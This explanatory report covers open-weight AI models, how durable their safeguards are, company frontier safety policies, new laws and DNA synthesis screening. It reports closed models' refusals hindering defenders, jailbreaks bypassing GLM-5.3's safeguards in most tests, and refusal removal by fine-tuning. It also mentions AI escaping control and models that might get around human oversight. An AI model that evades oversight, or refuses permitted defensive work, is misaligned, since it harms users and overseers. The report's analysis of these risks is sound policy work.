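Perfect security would not stop another developer from reaching the same capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. As far as anyone has reported, those restrictions held, but GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with similar capability, came out about four months later. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

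### How open models respond to dangerous requests

In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning biology that could help with either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that safeguards matter as much as capability. A criminal may well find a slightly weaker model that refuses nothing more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

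SaferAI's result also shows that the two kinds of model are hard to compare. A tester cannot measure the full ability of a model that won't attempt the tasks, unless its developer supplies a version without safeguards. And a model that answers every question in a test may still not give an amateur enough help to carry out an attack.

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The screening and monitoring could protect Z.ai's own service, but only the refusal training could be included in the released weights.

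That training seems to have had little effect. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models, but the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and chose the techniques, so the comparison deserves some caution. Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Z.ai may have meant the model to help with authorised security testing, which could excuse the lack of refusals, because a test task can look very much like authorised work.

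### Safeguards meant to last

Since users can remove refusals, some researchers try to make models that lack the dangerous knowledge. The most direct method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, had a second program check them, and trained new models without the documents it rejected.

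The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what previous safeguards added after training could withstand.

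This is a strong result for a safeguard on an open model, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the whole attempt took about 1.2×10^19 operations. One chip of the speed assumed earlier could perform these in under nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can hinder an individual with little money or expertise, but not that it would stop a well-funded group with enough suitable text.

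Filtering also didn't stop O'Brien and colleagues' models from using dangerous material supplied with a question, for instance by a search tool. A person who already has the right documents could then get help understanding them. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, and GLM-5.3 has over a hundred times as many weights as the models in the experiment.

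Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. It takes much less computation than training again from scratch, but it tends to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests a method between filtering and unlearning, in which biology knowledge is steered into a small set of weights during training and those weights are then deleted. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard form of unlearning. The method also worked better than filtering when some dangerous documents were mislabeled, which is likely in a collection of billions. These models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

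Other researchers try to make the weights hard to alter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulated attempts to remove the safeguards during training and adjusted the model to withstand them. The model then resisted hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat this method and a similar one. According to Gomes, AISI still judged in 2025 that such safeguards were insufficient and that users could remove them within minutes.

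Before releasing a model, a publisher can at least test what it could do if someone altered it. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This finding was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but the same test on a stronger model could have a much more worrying result.

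### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Dangerous work in biology depends heavily on specific knowledge, such as how to make a particular virus more transmissible. Relatively few documents contain this knowledge, and most users never need it. A developer can remove these documents from the training data and still have a model that writes, programs and explains ordinary biology well. Some medical researchers would lose useful help, but they could perhaps use a hosted model whose provider verifies their identity.

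Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires the same understanding of code as repairing it, so a developer who removed everything useful to an attacker from a model would also ruin its ability to program. A developer could leave descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but a model that programs well can invent new attacks.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further in programming and finding security flaws, rather than training a new model from scratch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model's score on a test of building attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, although Z.ai had only intended to improve its ability to find flaws. A model can learn to attack programs by trial and error because a computer can check whether each attack works. Biology is harder to learn this way because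 checking many of the answers requires a laboratory.

### Copies and independent builders

Even a perfect, permanent safeguard would restrict only people who use a copy of the model that has it. Developers who build their own models choose their own training data, even if they use the leading developers' published methods, and they can find papers that another developer left out in libraries and on the internet. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is a partial exception because the existing model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks, but the builder can add the missing material from another source.

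A lasting safeguard is most useful while the people it is meant to stop depend on copies of models trained by others. Nearly all individuals and small groups are now in this position, because they can run a frontier model but cannot afford to train one. Until costs fall enough for them to do so, a lasting safeguard could keep a dangerous capability away from many people who would misuse it. It would do little to stop a state or a large company, which could train its own model.

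A lasting safeguard also has to be in every sufficiently capable open model, since a malicious user will choose one without it. Suppose each publisher has a 90% chance of using such a safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 73% with three publishers and 35% with ten. An unprotected model cannot be recalled once it is released, so the chance keeps falling as more models come out. Few companies publish open models near the frontier, so an agreement between them is possible in principle.

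### Whether to restrict open weights

Toh and Jain argue that access to a model should narrow as its capability rises. They propose three tiers: models for learning would be open to everyone, models for research would require registration and checks that increase with capability, and the most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations through a monitored service. An independent body would assign each model to a tier. They recognise that open weights allow private use, independent research, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. They say the lower tiers would preserve these benefits. The main reason for restricting the top tier is that a release cannot be reversed if the model turns out to be dangerous.

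Opponents answer that restrictions also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on leading closed models blocked their work because it looked like an attack, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. In a letter that month, over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Papadatos thinks such arguments overstate the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Trusted access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions might have solved Hugging Face's problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

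The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that governments favouring one kind of model would endanger innovation and liberty more than open models do. It notes that some criticism of open models comes from companies that compete with them. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side, since it sells chips to people who run their own models. In *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents power from becoming concentrated. Wide access does make users less dependent on a few suppliers, though copies of one model do little to check a company with far more chips.

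Gomes makes a different objection, that restricting open models may reduce safety by moving users where nobody can see what they do. If people cannot lawfully get a good open model, they may use unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or models from developers who publish less about their testing. This would affect poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs, so many governments must either download a model or depend on a foreign supplier.

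The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These are examples of people evading restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a government restricts open weights. Displacement also matters less for catastrophic misuse than for everyday use. A hospital that turns to an obscure foreign model may become less safe, but someone planning a biological attack would have avoided monitored services anyway.

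Gomes proposes keeping weights available and putting the safeguards in the chips, which would record or limit what people do with a model. That could in principle extend some of a host's control to downloaded copies, but it depends on the on-chip mechanisms discussed earlier, which are far from ready.

If the United States alone banned the publication of open-weight models, people everywhere could still download Chinese ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where Xi Jinping has supported open weights. The ban would keep a dangerous capability from the public only if an American open-weight model would have been the first to offer it, and only until a foreign developer published a model as good.

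## Company commitments and national laws

So far the leading AI companies have mostly made their own safety rules, and many have published what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a policy. Some laws now require large developers to have one, but these laws don't apply to many builders.

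### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that capability needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to hold the model back or stop developing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI must then secure the model during development and protect it against misuse before release. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then "halt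 further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards, even if it never plans to release the model.

Tests seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so a policy also has to settle what happens in doubtful cases. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could make a convincing case that the model was well below the threshold. Its testers also had to try versions without refusal training, because someone who stole the model could remove the effects of that training. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards or an equally good temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

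OpenAI had to apply its own rules in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI isolated its test environments, tightened protection of the weights, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

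OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes stop work voluntarily, even to its own disadvantage. But the pause was partial, and development of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also set the standard, judged whether it had met that standard, and was rewriting the framework at the same time. Its actions did not affect models built by anyone else.

### The cost of pausing alone

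A company that pauses loses sales, and perhaps staff and its place at the frontier. The more developers there are, the less its pause reduces the danger. In the earlier illustration, each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one of them stops. With twenty developers, one company's pause lowers the chance only from 18.2% to 17.4%.

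Even this small gain depends on nobody taking the paused company's place. With misuse, somebody usually would, because a criminal who can't use one model can switch to another that is about as good. But when the danger is loss of control, a developer that stops removes one source of it whatever its rivals do, because each developer's system could escape by itself. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a much better excuse for releasing a model that criminals might use than for training one that its developer may not be able to control.

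A pause could also make things worse if customers and researchers moved to a less careful company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason for not promising to pause alone. If responsible developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Teams in the race models described earlier cut safety under the same pressure.

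### What companies promise if a rival is careless

Anthropic's position has changed the most. The first version of its policy, in 2023, let it loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By May 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another frontier developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

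Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The version in force since July separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned one of its future security standards into a recommendation for the industry, but did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

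The remaining promises depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that make AI progress about twice as fast.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
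- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will do at least as well as they do, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add for the same cost or less, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of this obliges Anthropic to pause if a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If Anthropic thinks the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose much of that risk anyway, it must explain its decision publicly. The explanation must include a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If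 this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

These promises will apply less often as the number of developers grows. Anthropic is released from its promise to delay when it leads if even one competitor is close behind, and from its promise to match its competitors on safety if even one of them is careless.

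In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

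Google DeepMind is less specific. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. In its 2025 framework, the company presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and left open whether it would adopt them if others did not. If a model reached one of these levels and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, Google DeepMind (2025) aimed to share information with governments where this would help make AI safe. This is only an aim, so it leaves the company a lot of freedom. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its higher security standard but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

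### Whether the exceptions are reasonable

The case for these clauses is strongest after a rival has published a model's weights. If anyone can get hacking help from GLM-5.3, for example, a hosted model that refuses to give the same help protects people very little, and its refusal may inconvenience defenders. A careful company that stays in business can also keep doing safety research and advising governments, and it has more influence over the industry than one that has dropped out.

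That argument applies only to capabilities that are already widely available. A model that is much better at hacking than GLM-5.3 creates a new danger, which the existence of GLM-5.3 does not excuse. OpenAI seems to have taken this view with Astra, since it tightened its safeguards in the same month that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

The main objection is that each exception can justify the next. One company relaxes a safeguard because a rival has none, and a third company then points to both. Each step may add little risk, but the risks add up. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum for everyone. The company that would profit from the exception also decides whether it applies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared, and GovAI's first reaction to Anthropic's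 rewrite was rather negative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't, and described outsiders who thought Anthropic had broken its word, some of whom now consider such commitments worthless.

Defenders can reply that a promise to pause means little if the company would drop it when it mattered. The promise can also distort the tests, because assessors are under great pressure to find a model safe if finding it dangerous would halt the whole business. A company that has made no such promise can report the danger more honestly, though it can also carry on after reporting it.

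Conditional promises may encourage rivals to be careful, because a company loses less by adding an expensive safeguard if it knows that its competitors will add one too. This only works if companies can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions hold. Three companies might be able to check on one another, but it is hard to see how fifty could, especially if some of them work in secret.

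### Whom the laws reach

A law can remove some of the disadvantage of taking safety measures alone by requiring competitors to take them too. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even if it publishes the weights. The Act does not cover AI built solely for military or national-security purposes.

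California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework. The law therefore makes a voluntary policy partly binding, but the company writes the policy. It can include an exception for when rivals are careless, and it can change the policy later if it publishes its reasons.

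Companies that sell in both California and the EU can meet the two laws together. OpenAI, for example, uses one process for the risks that California law calls catastrophic and EU law calls systemic. The process covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

Both laws use training compute to decide who is covered, so they share the weakness of compute thresholds described earlier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already below California's threshold. The revenue test also exempts smaller companies from the main duties, which is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

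The EU can fine a foreign company or order it to withdraw a model. A company with European customers will probably take this seriously, but one that earns nothing in Europe has little to lose. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Under European guidelines, someone who alters another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so the person who makes an open model more dangerous usually has no duties under this part of the law.

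A government can test an open-weight model without a foreign developer's consent, as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 showed. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but if the weights are already public, a bad result comes too late to prevent the release.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work, an outside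 auditor check them again, and an independent committee of the board make sure the company fixes any problems.

In early December the White House announced dates for this work. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

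Outside auditors would be an improvement, since AI companies have mostly tested their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. The companies will meet to develop shared standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, and a company that missed a deadline would mainly face embarrassment.

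The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the December announcement. Amazon and the Chinese open-weight developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not signed.

| Builder | EU AI Act | California's law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American company selling a frontier model worldwide | Yes | Yes, if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Only the six signatories |
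| Chinese company publishing open weights | Yes, but hard to enforce | Hard to enforce | No |
| Person altering a downloaded model | Rarely | Probably not | No |
| Secret military project in another country | No | No | No |

The rules are strictest for the companies that already take the most precautions. The rules are still useful while those companies have the most capable models, because new dangers will probably appear in those models first. They do much less about the same capability a year later, when builders in the lower rows of the table have it.

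### Safety that builders choose for themselves

Builders outside the law may still adopt a safety method if it is worth its price to them. The price, or safety cost, is the money, time or capability that a builder gives up to make its system safe. Let c be that cost, and let b be the private benefit, such as fewer accidents, a more reliable product and less risk of a lawsuit. A self-interested builder adopts the method if

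b > c

Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people other than the builder. If a safety method has a cost c and a benefit b to the builder, and a benefit B to everyone, the problem arises when b < c < B. The method is then worth using, but a builder that considers only its own interests will not use it. A law can solve this by penalising builders that do not use it, which in effect raises b. Researchers can solve it by lowering c, and they don't need to know who the builders are.

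*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. For a builder that spends $100 million a year on compute, a similar overhead would cost $20 million. If the private benefit of monitoring were spread evenly among such builders from nothing to $30 million, a third of them would adopt it at that cost. If better methods cut the cost to $5 million, five-sixths would adopt it without any law or inspection.

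The example also shows that making safety cheaper only helps so much. The one-sixth who still refuse are those who see the least value in monitoring, and they may well be the most careless. The earlier calculation with one careless builder among several careful ones showed that such a small group can account for most of the risk. Persuading them that an accident would hurt them too might do more good than cutting the cost further.

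Competition also gives builders a reason to avoid delay. Suppose a 20% overhead applied to all of a builder's training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability 6-fold a year, the overhead would delay each capability by about five weeks (ln 1.2 / ln 6 is about 0.1 years). At 3-fold a year, the delay would be two months. Some open models are only about two months behind the frontier, so their developers would notice either delay, while a private person who is years behind has less reason to care.

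Safety methods spread most easily when they also improve the product. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots much more useful, so developers around the world adopted it without being told to. But a better product attracts more customers and money, which can speed up the race.

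### Who has adopted safety methods

The leading companies copy one another's practices. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. The twelve developers on METR's list include some well behind the frontier, such as Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Written safety policies have therefore spread to companies with far less money than OpenAI, although such policies cost little and don't prove that anyone follows them.

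No Chinese company is on the list. But Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed a set of international commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included a promise to publish such a policy.

Chinese developers' safety practices are mixed. DeepSeek reports that a late stage of R1's training was intended to make the model both helpful and harmless. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 refusal training and two weeks of outside testing, though the refusal training was weak. American companies had used both measures first, and no American law required Z.ai to copy them. This pattern fits the comparison of b and c. Two weeks of testing cost little and may reassure customers, whereas strong refusals would annoy the security professionals Z.ai may have hoped to attract. These are only a handful of cases, however, and outsiders know little about what the companies do internally.

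Publishing a safety method can help people who want to misuse a model. A detailed description of a filter shows attackers what to avoid, and someone making a weapon could use a list of the documents a developer removed from its training data as a reading list. Developers can usually share the general method and withhold such details. A method is also useful only to those who can apply it. Someone who downloads a finished model, for example, can't filter the data it was trained on.

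Making safety measures less expensive has the least effect on builders who want an unsafe system. Refusal training would hinder someone planning a biological attack, so they would not use it even if it were free. But the same person has good reason to want a system that follows orders and does not escape. Inexpensive, reliable alignment methods could therefore make even criminals and hostile states less likely to lose control of their systems, while giving them better tools for misuse.

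## Protecting the targets of attack

Defences that protect the targets of attack can keep working after chip controls, built-in safeguards and company promises have failed, because they do not depend on cooperation from AI developers. A laboratory supplier can turn away a suspicious customer without knowing which AI model, if any, the customer consulted, and a hospital can repair its own software. But these defences take a great deal of work by hospitals, software makers, suppliers and health agencies, much of it before the danger arises.

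### Stages at which a society can adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI capability to a disaster into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Measures at the first two stages change which AI exists or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the last three stages adaptation, because they reduce the damage while taking the AI and its spread as given. Of these measures, avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

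In one example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its computers and steal weapon designs to sell to a foreign state. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against the rest, it can train staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, false documents mixed with the real ones will make the stolen files less useful.

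The effects of these layers multiply. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops 90% of the rest, and remedy prevents serious damage in half of those that get through, only 2.5% of attempts do serious damage. These figures are illustrative, and the share would be higher if one weakness, such as a dishonest employee, defeated several layers at once.

Societies adapt without a plan, but slowly. They took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues therefore propose a continuous cycle of forecasting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring how well they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. This capacity depends on early information, such as tests of unreleased models.

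The framework also covers a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Governments could require trials before AI makes certain decisions, as they do for new medicines. They could also keep a person in charge of the most serious decisions and remove AI systems that do harm. These rules apply to the organisations that use AI, so they work no matter who built the model. But people can remove a harmful system only while they still have the power to do so.

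### The adaptation buffer

The time a society has to prepare depends partly on the lag between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer".

Toner's argument starts from the fact that a given AI capability gets cheaper to achieve over time. A government that wants to control the best AI in the world can concentrate on a few enormous clusters, but keeping a given capability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year.

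Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons took less and less uranium to make. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and still miss more of what they were looking for. Real nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, which is one reason nuclear controls are a poor guide to AI.

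Toner concludes that governments should stop trying to keep a fixed capability scarce forever and use the lag to prepare for its spread. The buffer opens when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and closes when the capability is widely available. Let F be the warning that forecasters give before the capability reaches the frontier, L the lag between the frontier and wide availability, and D the time a defence takes to put in place. The defence is ready in time if

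D ≤ F + L

Better forecasts increase F, and companies can improve them by, for example, running trials that measure how much their models help novices with biology. Keeping new models private for longer increases L, and Toner supports limited restrictions for that purpose. She disagrees with plans such as the one from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which she understands as trying to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely.

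For AI that helps novices make known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer had already begun, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes a later trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks involved in making a virus, but the group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and much stronger models have appeared since.

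Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, leaving too little time to deal with any of them. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, ending the buffer without warning. The argument also covers only misuse. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to the risk of an AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

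### Screening DNA orders

Biology has an unusually good control point outside AI: the supply of made-to-order DNA. Engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic almost always requires such DNA, and only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length pieces. IFP puts 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. It looked at more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Unlike an order for pipettes, which reveals little about what the buyer intends, an order for DNA shows both who is buying and what the sequence is. The supplier can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones, check the customer, and refuse or report the order.

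Nucleic acid synthesis screening has taken a long time to develop. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced its first measures in 2009. The US government followed with recommendations in 2010 and expanded them in 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a progression of reactive steps.

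On 5 November 2026, the United States adopted its strictest DNA screening policy so far. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which must block any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

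Privately funded buyers are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other criticisms from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time.

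The existing system has done badly in tests, mainly because many suppliers screen poorly or not at all. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. IFP describes a 2025 study that reached a similar conclusion. The study's methods were hotly debated, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion.

The screening software itself is in better condition. In October 2025, researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past it, at least in computer tests. Screening companies had shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The improved tools flagged about 97% of the problem sequences, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Somebody will have to keep paying for such updates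 as AI gets better at designing proteins.

### How many suppliers must screen

Gammack, who works in the industry, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. A buyer needs only one supplier. IFP replies that this warning overlooks deterrence and reporting, because a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen orders risks an investigation every time they buy.

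A simple calculation shows how much difference reporting makes. Let s be the share of suppliers that would stop a dangerous order, and r the chance that a buyer whose order is stopped gives up or gets caught. Otherwise the buyer tries another supplier at random. The chance that somebody eventually fills the order is

(1 − s) / (1 − s(1 − r))

The table assumes that screening works 90% of the time where suppliers use it, so s is 0.9 times the share that screen.

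| Suppliers that screen | Nobody caught or discouraged (r = 0) | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 11% |

Refusing an order does little to stop a buyer who can keep trying without consequences, so the new policy's requirement to report flagged orders to agencies such as the FBI may matter as much as the list of dangerous sequences.

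IFP's own model also accounts for people who don't order because they fear being caught, and for buyers who find out which suppliers don't screen. In this model, screening brings little benefit until 50% to 60% of suppliers do it, after which the benefit grows rapidly. IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and for nine in ten suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated these targets in November, with a target date of 2030.

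This works only if buyers stay unsure which suppliers screen, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do. But researchers with federal grants will have to know which suppliers are certified, and that could help others guess which ones to avoid.

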